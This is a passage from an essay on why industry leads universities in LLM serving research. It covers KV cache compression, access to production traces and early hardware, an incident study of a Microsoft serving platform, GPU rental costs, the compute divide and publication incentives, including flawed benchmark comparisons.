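So the engine transforms the query once and compares it directly with the stored latents. It can handle the values in a similar way.

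Most current models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that depends on that position. This makes the matrices harder for the engine to combine, because the rotation falls between them and differs for each pair of tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the model therefore has a separate short key that carries only the position, and that the engine caches this key too.

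In DeepSeek-V3, the latent has 512 numbers and the positional key has 64. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache takes (512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. Ordinary attention with the same 128 heads would need about 4 MB per token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, compared the model with two others that use grouped-query attention. The last column shows their figures multiplied by 200,000.

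| Model | Attention | Cache per token | Cache for 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 70 KB | 14 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Grouped-query | 328 KB | 66 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 516 KB | 103 GB |

DeepSeek trained the compressing matrix together with the rest of the model, so the model learned to work with the information the latent could hold. An operator cannot get the same result by changing a setting in vLLM. Llama, for example, was not trained to compress its keys and values into a latent, and forcing it to do so without retraining would damage its answers. The designer also has to commit to the latent before training begins. DeepSeek could compare designs by training models from scratch, which few outsiders can afford.

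Researchers other than a model's original developer can also make this change, though. In *Towards Economical Inference*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), from Fudan University and other Chinese institutions, added latent attention to finished models. They removed the rotation from the parts of the keys where it mattered least, split the weight matrices into smaller ones that approximated them, and then trained the model a little more to recover lost performance. Shrinking the cache of Meta's Llama 2 7B by 87.5% lowered its average benchmark score of 60.2 by 1.3 points. The smallest model they tried lost 3.3 points for the same reduction.

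The extra training used 6 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the 2 trillion in Llama 2's original training. Assuming six operations per weight per token and an H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak, this would take about 180 GPU-hours and cost $360 at $2 per hour. Training the model from scratch would cost roughly $120,000 on the same assumptions. Many university groups could afford the conversion, although a 7-billion-weight model is very small by frontier standards.

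Others have continued this work. *CARE* (2026) starts from the same problem, that retraining a large model from scratch costs too much. *Freeze the Decoder, Heal the Encoder* (2026) repairs a converted model with as few as 5 million tokens, training only the part that produces the latent. *GaugeRoPE* (2026) reports a cache 5.85 times smaller at close to the original quality, with up to 2.48 times the decode throughput. But a smaller cache doesn't guarantee faster serving, because the gain also depends on how the engine stores the latents and whether it has code written for them (*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey).

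An outsider therefore needs the model's weights and enough compute to train it further. For open models, the developer's advantage is mainly a head start. Ji's team published about nine months after DeepSeek described its design. For Claude or GPT, nobody outside the company can attempt the conversion.

Developers can build other serving aids into a model. DeepSeek-V3 has an extra one-layer module, trained alongside the main model, that predicts further tokens. This module acts as a draft model for speculative decoding, so an operator doesn't have to train one separately.

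A model's developer can also prepare its serving software before release, while everyone else has to wait. In *Rethink LLM Inference Abstractions*, a talk for Inferact, the company behind vLLM, Qiao (2026) says that each new architecture requires its own complicated code in the engine. Inferact was recruiting engineers for such work, so Qiao had a reason to stress the difficulty. But the need for new code gives the developer a head start, unless it shares the design with the engine's maintainers in advance.

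### Hardware before release

There is much less evidence about early hardware, partly because chip makers often require confidentiality from customers who receive it. The closest public account is DeepSeek's, which shows how much a team can do without that hardware.

In DeepSeek-V3, each token has to visit nine of the model's experts, which may sit on different GPUs. Suppose each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time, and sending a token to an expert and back takes three bytes for each of about 7,000 numbers. Over a network that carries 50 GB per second, the transfer takes

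3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

Zhao and colleagues count two such periods per layer, because the system alternates between two batches to keep the GPUs busy. Over 61 layers, that makes 14.8 ms per token, or at most 67 tokens per second for each user. They then apply the formula to Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs at 900 GB per second, and get a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second.

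The calculation used published specifications, so an outsider could have done it. But Zhao and colleagues stress that nobody had tested the higher figure. The calculation assumes that arithmetic takes no longer than communication and ignores delays that appear only on a real machine. A company with early access could find those delays and adjust its next model before competitors received the hardware.

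FlashAttention-3 gives some reason to doubt that early access to hardware is much of an advantage by itself. When it appeared, almost two years after the H100 went on sale, it was faster than the attention library from Nvidia, which had designed the chip. However, two of its six authors worked at Nvidia, so outsiders did not develop it alone.

### What breaks in production

A benchmark usually runs on healthy machines for a few hours, whereas an operator has to keep a service running through faulty hardware, bad updates and sudden surges in demand. In *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues analysed 156 serious incidents on a large Microsoft serving platform between April and June 2025. The six researchers, all at Microsoft, assigned each incident to one cause using incident records, follow-up reports, system logs and the responsible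 engineers' playbooks.

| Cause | Incidents | Common problems |
|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | 94 | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 | Faulty deployment templates, bad machines |
| Model configuration | 25 | Missing or incorrect request headers |
| Operations | 6 | Problems during software rollouts |

KV cache errors made up about 5% of the engine failures, or roughly five incidents, while timeouts were about eight times as common. Researchers give the cache a great deal of attention, but it rarely brought this service down.

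Automatic monitoring caught 74% of the incidents before a customer reported them, but people still handled most of the response. In 75 cases, staff watched the system and decided it needed no repair. Another 44 required an urgent change to code or configuration. The median incident took six to eight hours to resolve, depending on the month. In May, the 75th percentile was 49 hours, so about a quarter of that month's incidents took at least that long, although the study's abstract describes resolution times of "up to 49 hours".

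Operating a service can reveal problems that a researcher measuring tokens per second on a test cluster would probably never come across. In one case, some customers' requests were failing because connections timed out while the model was still producing a long answer. Engineers added a mechanism to keep those connections alive, and one affected customer's timeout rate fell from 2.72% to 0.01% of requests between February and May 2025. Ranganathan and colleagues excluded periods with other major changes, but they had no comparison group, so part of the drop could have another cause.

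### Sticky information and tacit knowledge

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, gave a general account of such advantages in a 1994 article. He called information "sticky" when it costs a lot to transfer in a form the recipient can use. Information can be sticky because it is hard to write down, the recipient lacks the background to understand it, or its owner refuses to share it. Von Hippel argued that people tend to solve problems where the sticky information is. If a problem needs sticky information from two places, the work moves back and forth between them.

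This fits the large number of serving research teams that mix academic and company researchers. A doctoral student can work at Alibaba with customer requests that the company cannot easily share outside. The student brings time and research skills that a busy engineering team may lack.

The four kinds of access are hard to share for different reasons. A workload trace is already a computer file, so the main obstacles to sharing it are privacy and commercial secrecy. Company policy also determines who sees unreleased models and chips. Experience of failures is harder to share, even for a willing company, because engineers may not realise which parts of their knowledge are important.

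The sociologist Harry Collins documented this difficulty in a 1974 study of British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. Published articles described the device, but Collins found no laboratory that had made one work from written instructions alone. Every successful group had personal contact with people who had already built one. Groups did not succeed by talking only to a go-between who understood the laser but had never built one.

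Collins later described a laser that worked only if the wire from a capacitor to an electrode was short. A circuit diagram shows that two parts are connected but not how long the wire between them should be, so a physicist could follow the diagram correctly and still build a laser that did not work. Collins used the term "tacit knowledge" for skills and details like these, which people pass on by working together, often without noticing.

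Software should be easier to copy than a laser, because the published code contains every detail the computer needs. Someone can download vLLM and get PagedAttention without contacting its Berkeley developers. Even a written description can be enough. Kwon's team wrote their own version of Orca from its paper, though they could not check whether it was as fast as the original.

But an operator can't learn from code which of its settings will suit next month's traffic, or whether an alarm needs a response. Microsoft's staff made that kind of judgment in 75 of the 156 incidents. Collins's findings therefore apply better to running a service than to copying a technique.

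### Whether outsiders can get the same access

Outsiders can now download open models and production traces, and can intern at the companies that have the rest, which is an objection to premise 3. Open models do help them a great deal. Ji and colleagues, for example, could not have tested their conversion on Llama without its weights. But outsiders get an open model's weights only after the main design decisions have been made, and they still cannot download the most widely used closed models.

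Released traces have become much better. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, published a full year of traffic from Chutes, a company that hosts open models and customers' own models. The researchers came from Chutes, the University of Chicago and Harvard. Their trace covers 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models and records which user sent each request and which server handled it. It is larger than the dataset behind ServeGen, and anyone can use it.

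| Trace | Requests | Period | Missing from the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba sample released by Wang and colleagues | 259,000 | 2 hours | Text, user identities |
| TraceLab | 357,000 | 8 months | Text, codes for matching cached text |
| ServeGen | 3.54 billion studied | 4 months | The full request records, replaced mainly by fitted statistics |
| Chutes | 6.12 billion | 1 year | Text, labels linking requests into conversations |

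Over the year covered by the Chutes trace, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than a hundred, so the balance of work shifted from decode towards prefill. A two-hour sample could not have shown this change. A system tuned to the first month's traffic could have been badly matched to the last month's.

Because of the missing fields, Nixon and colleagues also had to guess which requests belonged to the same conversation. For each request, they looked for earlier requests by the same user to the same model whose prompt and answer would together fit inside the new prompt, and chose the one that left the least room. This method can mistakenly join two unrelated documents, and it misses conversations that an application has shortened.

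They then used the reconstructed conversations to test rules for discarding cached text. Sophisticated rules from web and storage systems often did no better than LRU. Wang's rule did beat LRU at Alibaba, but it uses the type of each request, such as a question about a file or a web search, which the Chutes trace doesn't record. A researcher with only the public data could therefore confirm that LRU is hard to beat without learning that request types can help.

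In *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) show how much researchers can still learn from public data. They compared 11 traces, ten of which other groups had already released. In Alibaba's consumer chats, discarding the cache after one idle minute would have kept only 22% of the possible reuse within conversations. Waiting five minutes would have kept 73%, but about half of the stored cache would then have belonged to conversations that were already over. They suggest that applications should tell the storage system when a conversation ends.

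Chen and colleagues found no usable public trace of research agents that split a task among several helpers, so they ran 50 such tasks themselves on a single A100. They ran the tasks one at a time, with a small model and a reduced number of helpers. Their trace shows how helpers reuse text within a task, but not how thousands of users would compete for the same machines.

Chen did this work as an intern at IBM Research, although the data came almost entirely from public sources. Other students depend much more on their host company. ServeGen's first author, Xiang, lists both Peking University and Alibaba as affiliations and worked with request records that the public cannot obtain.

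Internships and joint appointments therefore give university researchers insider access, but only while the company allows it. The company decides which data they see and what they may publish, and it may also choose the problem. Students who return to the university keep their experience but can no longer use the company's logs. Such access weakens premise 3 as a claim about universities, since some of their members have it, but supports the premise as a claim about outsiders, because these students had to become partial insiders first.

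The objection is strongest for traffic, where a determined outsider can now learn much of what an operator knows, at least for open models. It is weaker for closed models and early hardware, and has little force for failures, because model weights and request times don't show how engineers kept a service running. Outsiders have used some released traces for further research, but nothing comparable to the Chutes trace exists for incidents.

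### A conference track for experience from industry

Conferences can encourage companies to publish more of what they learn. MLSys, a leading conference on machine learning and systems, added an industry track in 2026. Its *Call for Industry Track Submissions* invites accounts of real systems, including planned ones and cancelled ones that offer useful lessons. Submissions do not need a new method, and reviewers judge them on impact, technical quality, clarity and the lessons from building the system. Reviewers for the main research track consider novelty, quality and impact.

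This removes one obstacle to publishing operating experience. The repair that kept Microsoft's connections alive would be hard to present as scientifically novel, but other operators could benefit from reading about it. Authors may also name their company and products, which the research track's anonymity rules forbid. The call lists the DeepSeek-V3 hardware paper as an example of suitable work.

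The call for papers requires the first author and most of the others to come from industry, and it excludes small or exploratory projects, such as internships, that aren't based on a real system. Wang's study of KV cache reuse would not have qualified, because six of its nine authors, including the first, were at Shanghai Jiao Tong. University researchers can read the resulting papers but will rarely lead them. Companies also don't have to release the data they used, so readers may learn that a method worked in production without being able to find out why.

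## Compute scarcity: what serving experiments need and what universities have

A researcher who has downloaded an open model and a year of traffic data still needs accelerators to run serving experiments. According to the compute explanation, universities trail companies mainly because they don't have enough accelerators.

The argument that compute explains the companies' lead starts with the size of their services. An engineer wants to know whether a method will work on hundreds of GPUs, and some problems, such as congestion on the network between them, don't arise with four. A small group is unlikely to notice such a problem and can't test a solution. It also runs fewer experiments, because its members may wait days for a turn on a shared cluster. Compute can also explain the universities' successes. In 2022 and 2023 the best-known open models still fit on a single server, so a university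 group could test its ideas at a realistic size.

If this is right, universities should do best where experiments are small and fall further behind as experiments get bigger.

### What a month of experiments costs

Research on memory management can require very little compute. *vAttention* (2024), which presents an alternative to PagedAttention, comes with instructions for reproducing its main results. The smallest model, with 6 billion weights, needs one Nvidia A100. The other two models each need two A100s joined by a fast link. The experiments take a day or two in total.

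Testing a whole engine on a large model takes more GPUs. Kwon and colleagues ran PagedAttention on one A100 for a model with 13 billion parameters, four for 66 billion, and eight, a full server, for 175 billion. Experiments that separate prefill from decode take several servers. *DistServe* (2024) used four servers with eight A100s each.

Operators spread the largest mixture-of-experts models over many more GPUs. DeepSeek's smallest production deployment of V3 uses 32 GPUs for prefill and 320 for decode, according to its technical report. Research on routing and failures may require a live fleet. The memory manager from Prism, a 2026 OSDI paper, runs on more than 10,000 GPUs.

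EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent of an H100 at $2.95 per hour on November 28, 2026. At that rate, one H100 costs about $2,150 for a month of about 730 hours.

| Experiment | Example | GPUs | Rent for one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory management, small model | PagedAttention, 13 billion weights | 1 | $2,150 |
| Scheduling and memory on one server | PagedAttention, 175 billion weights | 8 | $17,200 |
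| Separate prefill and decode | *DistServe* | 32 | $68,900 |
| Very large mixture-of-experts model | DeepSeek-V3 | 352 | $758,000 |
| Live fleet | Prism | 10,000 | $21.5 million |

Most of the university experiments used the older and cheaper A100, so the table shows what similar equipment would cost a group starting now. Rental prices are uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same week of October. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, although EconoTimes reported that the H100 was getting slightly more expensive. Token prices don't show what an experiment costs either, since the two moved in opposite directions in 2026, according to Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same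 time* (2026).

The university group in the earlier example, with $500,000 a year for compute, could rent four servers for about seven months or DeepSeek's arrangement for 20 days.

Running the final measurements for a paper costs much less than renting GPUs for a month. Renting two H100s for two days, enough to repeat the vAttention results, costs $283. But a team also needs GPUs for the many versions of a system it builds before the one it publishes.

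Costs add up even on one server. Kwon and colleagues replayed an hour of traffic in most of their tests but only 15 minutes for the largest model, "due to the cost limit". Renting eight GPUs now costs about $24 an hour. The team had to test vLLM, FasterTransformer and three versions of Orca at many request rates on two datasets. If that took a hundred runs, an hour for each would cost about $2,400 today. The team had gifts from eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Intel, and still shortened its tests of the largest model. The researchers were able to invent PagedAttention despite the shortage, but it limited how thoroughly they could measure the method.

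A university could rent 10,000 GPUs for an hour for $29,500, but it would still lack the users needed to study a live fleet. It could replay a recorded trace, but the trace wouldn't capture how users give up or retry when the system being tested answers slowly. Smaller tests can still teach a lot. In the ServeGen study, serving the real traffic required 24 copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, which ran on 48 A100s.

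### Earlier studies of the compute divide

The best-known evidence for the compute explanation comes from AI research in general. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used the term "compute divide" for the gap between large companies and non-elite universities. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and treated 2012 as the turning point, when a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and deep learning suddenly became popular. To estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without that shift, they combined publishing trends from conferences outside AI, where deep learning mattered less.

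By that comparison, large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and the 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

The top universities therefore gained almost as much as the companies, so there was a divide among universities as well as between universities and industry. Serving research looks similar, because much of the academic work comes from a few well-known institutions.

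The design cannot isolate the effect of compute, because deep learning also made large datasets and trained specialists more valuable, and companies had an advantage in both. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large companies hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. They also compared the wording of papers from the different groups and concluded that compute explained part of the divergence.

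*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most training compute for their time. Academic labs produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams produced about 81%.

They also examined the hardware used in 2,333 papers from the 2021 edition of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. On average, teams with industry members used hardware five times as powerful as that of academic teams, and about 30% of them had better hardware than any academic team. In a separate analysis of about 1.2 million publications, a 10% rise in words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in a topic's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written only by academics.

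These are correlations, and Besiroglu and colleagues do not attribute them only to a lack of money for GPUs. They point out that large clusters need dedicated engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and that academics often prefer questions that need less compute. A grant for GPUs would not change either.

The gap in training has not closed since. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 credited industry with nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024.

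### Too few GPUs

A research group can be short of compute because it has too few accelerators, has the wrong kind, or can use them only under rules that suit batch jobs rather than a continuously running service. Buying more GPUs mainly helps with the first problem.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers, mostly doctoral students, at 35 institutions in April 2024. Respondents reported what one person could use for one project, which is more informative here than how many GPUs a university owned. A typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some of the better-equipped could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU.

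A typical respondent could therefore have repeated the vAttention experiments and, with the right type of GPU, PagedAttention's tests on the two smaller models. Almost no respondents could have run a 32-GPU experiment.

Renting seldom made up for the shortage, because 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Universities have a good reason to buy instead, since Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a server with eight 80 GB A100s at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. If the university keeps its server busy for all five years, each GPU-hour costs about 57 cents, before electricity and staff. But a research group that buys still has the same A100s in year five, when the operators it wants to help may have moved to newer GPUs twice.

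The survey was small, and the researchers recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and on academic Slack channels, so people frustrated with their equipment may have been more likely to answer. Respondents' access to GPUs varied widely. One worked at an American liberal arts college that had only four gaming GPUs, all in one desktop computer. Another was in Switzerland, where universities were about to share 10,000 H100s, as many GPUs as Prism runs on.

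Public supercomputers could make up some of the shortfall, but they are oversubscribed. Garland reports in *While AI Data Centres Boom, Public Research Hits a Wall* that 245 projects applied for more than 2.2 billion hours on Australia's two national machines for 2026, nearly three times what was available. The success rate fell from the usual 70–80% to around 45%. Those projects come from many sciences, so the figures are weak evidence of demand for serving research. However, Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (October 2026) named AI research as a growing part of the pressure and described academics turning to private facilities that may not suit their work.

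In the United States, the National Science Foundation began piloting a national AI research resource in January 2024, with computing time from public agencies and companies. Britain has an AI Research Resource, which the government says is meant to address an "acute under-provision" of public computing for AI (*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). The government has promised to make it twenty times larger by 2030 and has just published a first evaluation (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*).

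Some of the British awards are already large. Academic Jobs, a recruitment site, describes a call in June 2026 that offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project, for six or twelve months. The largest award would keep 320 GPUs running for six months, as many as DeepSeek's smallest arrangement uses for decode. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, that award would be worth about $4.1 million. The call prioritized fields such as materials science, nuclear fusion and medical research, so a proposal to study serving would have had a weak claim. The call also offered no money to pay engineers.

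Besiroglu and colleagues also recommend reserving public computing for research that companies are likely to neglect, including work on safety and on problems with little commercial return. By that standard, research on making tokens cheaper for hyperscalers should not get public GPUs, but similar research for hospitals with a single server might.

### The wrong hardware

A group can have plenty of GPUs that are unsuitable for a given serving experiment. Nvidia's RTX 3090, the gaming GPU that respondents to the 2024 survey mentioned most often, has 24 GB of memory. The smallest model in PagedAttention's tests takes up 26 GB, so it doesn't fit on one card without quantization. An experiment on managing the memory left after loading a model also needs some of it free. The RTX 3090 cost about $1,300 at the time and an A100 about $19,000.

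The connection between servers can matter as much as the GPUs. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several servers. Those respondents could not run experiments that put prefill and decode on separate machines, however many GPUs the cluster had.

Even *DistServe* used a slow network for its experiments. Its servers exchanged data at 25 gigabits per second, a sixteenth of the speed of a 400-gigabit link. At that speed, the cache for a 10,000-token prompt on Llama 3 70B would take about a second to transfer. *DistServe* avoided this delay by splitting the model into stages and placing the prefill and decode copies of each stage in the same server, so that the cache travelled over the server's fast internal links. In its tests, the transfer accounted for less than 0.1% of the total delay and took under 30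 milliseconds for more than 95% of requests.

The researchers' poor network led them to develop a method that other operators with poor networks can use. But they could study the version of their system for fast networks only in simulation, which left a gap in the evidence.

National supercomputers can have the wrong hardware too. Japan's Fugaku has roughly seven times Australia's supercomputing capacity, according to Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*, but it has no GPUs, so it would be of little use for testing a GPU serving engine. Dawn, one of the first two machines in Britain's AI Research Resource, opened with Intel GPUs, but researchers who study serving write most of their low-level code for Nvidia's.

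### Rules made for batch jobs

On most supercomputers, a researcher submits a job, waits until enough processors are free and then has them for a fixed time. The University of Sydney's *Sydney Scheme*, a guide to using Australia's national machines, says each job uses up credit according to its processors, memory, storage, duration and queue. This arrangement works well for simulations of the climate or of a molecule, but not for a service with real users, which has to stay up indefinitely and accept requests whenever they come. Much of the time, the service would also be using up credit while it waited for requests.

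Waiting for GPUs also slows other experiments. One respondent to the 2024 survey reported delays of two to three days, and another said delays grew much longer before conference deadlines.

Administrators also limit what users can change on a shared machine. SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources* reports that large shared machines are used surprisingly little for AI despite the demand for computing. It says that researchers often prefer to buy their own, weaker hardware, which sits idle part of the time. One suggested reason is that vendors write their AI tutorials for a single user with full administrator rights. SHAREing presents this as anecdote and hypothesis, but the problem would especially affect serving research, which often involves changing drivers or network settings.

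Some serving research is still possible under these rules. The PagedAttention and vAttention experiments, for example, were short enough to run as batch jobs. Some public facilities also provide computing on demand. Australia's Nectar Research Cloud offers virtual machines and GPUs this way, according to the University of Wollongong's *Research computing and systems*. OpenTela runs a continuous service on clusters built for batch jobs.

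The rules are a serious obstacle mainly for research that needs real users over weeks or months, such as work on failures. Universities could remove that obstacle without buying any GPUs, but someone would have to keep the service running.

### Does a shortage for training carry over to serving?

The data on large models concern training, which needs far more computing than serving experiments with the same models. Kwon and colleagues served a model the size of GPT-3 on eight A100s. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations at six per weight per token. Eight A100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed would need about eight years for that training.

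A university that could never have trained such a model could therefore still study how to serve it if someone else released the weights, as Meta had done with OPT.

Serving papers also come from a very different mix of institutions than large models do. Industry alone produced 81% of the large models of 2022 in the data that Besiroglu and colleagues used, but no company on its own wrote any of the fifteen serving papers at OSDI in 2026. Counts of papers and models aren't directly comparable, but the figures for training are still a poor measure of how far universities trail on serving.

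The OSDI programme gives mixed support to the prediction that universities do best where experiments are small. Company co-authors were absent from the session on resource-efficient serving, as the compute explanation predicts. But they were common in the first session on KV caches, even though a group can begin cache research with one GPU. Their companies may have contributed large clusters, but they may equally have contributed production traces or a place to deploy the system, which more GPUs would not replace.

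Training limits one part of serving research, the design of models that cost less to serve. A group that wants to compare two kinds of attention fairly may have to train a model with each. Such training is easier than many academics assume, at least for small models. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to train Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights that its developers trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Four A100s would need 41 days with default settings, or 18 days with the best combination of known efficiency methods.

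Training two such models would take 36 days on the four GPUs, or cost about $10,200 at the current rental price of an H100. But a model with a billion weights is tiny by today's standards, and the result might not hold for one several hundred times larger. Converting a finished model, as Ji's team did with Llama, is even cheaper but only works for changes that a model can adapt to after training. The compute explanation is therefore more convincing for model design than for scheduling or memory management.

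### Larger models and newer machines

A defender of the compute explanation can reply that one server was enough in 2023 but no longer is. Operators now serve mixture-of-experts models with hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, and results from a small cluster may not apply to them.

In most layers, DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 specialised experts, plus one that every token uses. With 32 users in the batch, each specialised expert gets an average of only one token per step, so batching does little to share each read of its weights among tokens. To give each expert 32 tokens, an operator needs about 1,024 users in the batch. If each user has 10,000 tokens of context, their caches take up 720 GB. The weights take up another 671 GB at 8 bits, which is already more than a single server's 640 GB. The caches and weights together need at least 18 H100s, which in practice means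 three servers, at about $51,700 a month.

A researcher who tested a scheduler with 32 users would be measuring a system limited by memory bandwidth, while an operator with thousands of users might be closer to the limit of its arithmetic units. In a mild example of this difference, PagedAttention's advantage over the more efficient versions of Orca shrank when the 175-billion-weight model handled short requests. The eight GPUs then had so much spare memory that even Orca could form large batches, and arithmetic became the bottleneck. Someone who ran only that test would have underrated PagedAttention.

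New hardware can reduce the number of GPUs a group needs while raising the price of getting started. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of memory, so one server with eight of them could hold everything in the DeepSeek example. At the $10.85 per hour that EconoTimes gave for a B300, renting that server costs $63,400 a month, nearly four times as much as one with H100s.

Researchers can't test how the network in a GB200 NVL72 rack behaves with all 72 GPUs under load if they have only eight. If each GPU costs the same as a B200, $9.52 per hour, a day on the rack costs about $16,500, almost as much as a month on an H100 server.

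The reply is therefore right about very large models and rack-scale networks, but not about all serving research. Many operators still run models that fit on one server, and the hospitals and schools in Huang's argument may never run larger ones. Ideas can also be developed at small scale and later shown to work on bigger machines, as happened with PagedAttention.

Researchers can sometimes simulate the hardware they lack. The simulator in *DistServe* predicted the share of requests that would meet their deadlines to within two percentage points of the real cluster, and the program that chose how to arrange the GPUs took minutes on ordinary processors. But the team could check the simulator only against the slow network it had, and a simulator includes only the effects its designers know about. *DistServe* also warned that a single failed decode machine could cripple the whole service, and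 left the problem for future work.

Other groups borrow the hardware. In 2025 the SGLang team came close to DeepSeek's reported serving speed using 96 H100s at the hosting company Atlas Cloud. Renting that many at the current price would cost about $207,000 a month. A hosting company has much more reason to lend a dozen servers to the developers of an engine its customers use than to an unknown group with an untested idea.

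## University incentives: papers, software maintenance and careers

A university group with enough GPUs still has to decide what to use them for. A method that cuts serving costs by 0.6% can save a large operator millions of dollars a year, but reviewers at a systems conference would probably consider it too small an advance for a paper. They might accept a threefold speedup over a badly configured rival system, even though an operator with a properly configured engine would gain nothing from it. If the incentive explanation is right, rewards like these hold universities back more than a lack of hardware does.

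### Credit for being first

Dasgupta and David's *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994) is an influential economic account of academic rewards. In it, scientists compete for priority, the credit for finding something first, which they can claim only by making the finding public. Whoever finds the same thing second gets little credit and adds little, because everyone can already use the result. In an earlier paper, *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985), they contrasted scientists with technologists, who want private income from their discoveries and so have less reason to share them. They considered this difference over disclosure more basic than how practical the research is or who pays for it. By their definition, the Google researchers who published speculative decoding were acting as scientists.

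The credit researchers get for being first to publish a method partly solves the problem that Arrow identified. A university group cannot collect the money its method saves large operators, but it can earn credit by giving the method away, which it has to do to be recognized.

But a group gets credit for being first only once, when it publishes, while a serving engine needs work whenever someone releases a new model or chip. A student who fixes a crash in the group's software a year later has not discovered anything new. Credit also requires a contribution that readers can separate from the rest of the system, and an engineer who improves performance by 30% by adjusting dozens of settings may not have one. Doctoral students also need results quickly, because they usually have to produce several papers in about five years.

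In *Publish or Ship?*, a panel proposal for the database conference VLDB, Chatterjee (2026) points out that researchers value novelty and engineers are promoted for shipping products, but neither group is rewarded for closing the gap between them. This is a problem for companies too, because an operator might save millions by adopting a published method, while the engineer who would have to adapt it might get more credit for launching something new. The MLSys industry track rewards such work, but mainly for authors in industry.

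Not everyone agrees that reviewers favour novelty. *The Center of AI Has Moved, Academia Has Not*, a short opinion post, says that novel work has become easier to reject than to publish, and that researchers spend their best hours pleasing reviewers and polishing benchmarks. Timothy Roscoe of ETH Zurich, in a talk abstract for the EuroSys OSCAR workshop, writes that few systems papers offer principles others can reuse and that researchers rarely cite the ones that do, so the field repeats ideas. If these critics are right, we would expect many papers to show that a new system beats its rivals without making clear why.

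### Flawed comparisons between systems

In *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025) from Georgia Tech, Microsoft and Intel looked for such problems in papers on twelve well-known serving systems, including Orca, vLLM, DistServe and Splitwise. They checked each paper for eight good practices.

| Practice | Papers that followed it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
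| Comparable implementations, or tests that isolate the new idea | 10 |
| Suitable choice of measures | 10 |
| Proper tuning of the rival systems | 9 |
| Up-to-date models | 9 |
| Full range of results, as well as averages | 5 |
| Delays that users would accept | 4 |
| Varied workloads | 3 |
| No rescaling of results that hides long waits | 3 |

No paper followed all eight. Splitwise did best with seven, and LoongServe, a system for very long prompts, did worst with two.

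Some of these flaws can make a system look far more useful than it is. The LoongServe paper divided each waiting time by the number of tokens in the prompt. By that measure, a wait of nearly three hours for a 100,000-token prompt becomes 100 milliseconds per token, which may sound fast. Averages can also hide long pauses. If a 200-token answer arrives at 30 milliseconds per token but freezes once for five seconds, the average is still only about 55 milliseconds per token.

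The study's example of good practice is NanoFlow, which reported 1.91 times the throughput of earlier systems. Its developers also tested the system's parts separately. The core idea, splitting batches into smaller pieces, contributed only 16%, and general engineering accounted for most of the gain. Few papers include such a breakdown, and authors who want credit for an idea have little reason to add one. But the breakdown matters a great deal to operators, because their own engines may already include the engineering.

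vLLM's paper followed only three of the eight practices. One of its faults was to test only models that keep separate keys and values for every attention head. Grouped-query attention has since made caches four to eight times smaller, so PagedAttention might have become less useful. In a 2026 simulation, Mo tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, which uses grouped-query attention. It still fitted 3.9 to 5.6 times as many simultaneous requests into memory as an engine that reserves space for the longest possible text. Today's engines no longer reserve memory that way, but the original idea survived a fairer test.

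The scores involve judgement. In the table, Agrawal and colleagues credit Orca and vLLM with realistic delays, but elsewhere they write that the gains in both papers often depended on unacceptably long waits for some users. Most of the team had also built one of the twelve systems, Sarathi-Serve, which scored six. Sarathi-Serve splits long prompts into chunks so that other users' answers can continue in between.

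The study is also weak evidence that academic incentives cause the flaws, because it includes no private company tests for comparison. Splitwise and Sarathi-Serve, which both had Microsoft co-authors, scored well, but so did NanoFlow, from a group led by the University of Washington. DistServe, which had a co-author from StepFun, scored only four. Companies that sell model serving also have reasons to publish flattering benchmarks.

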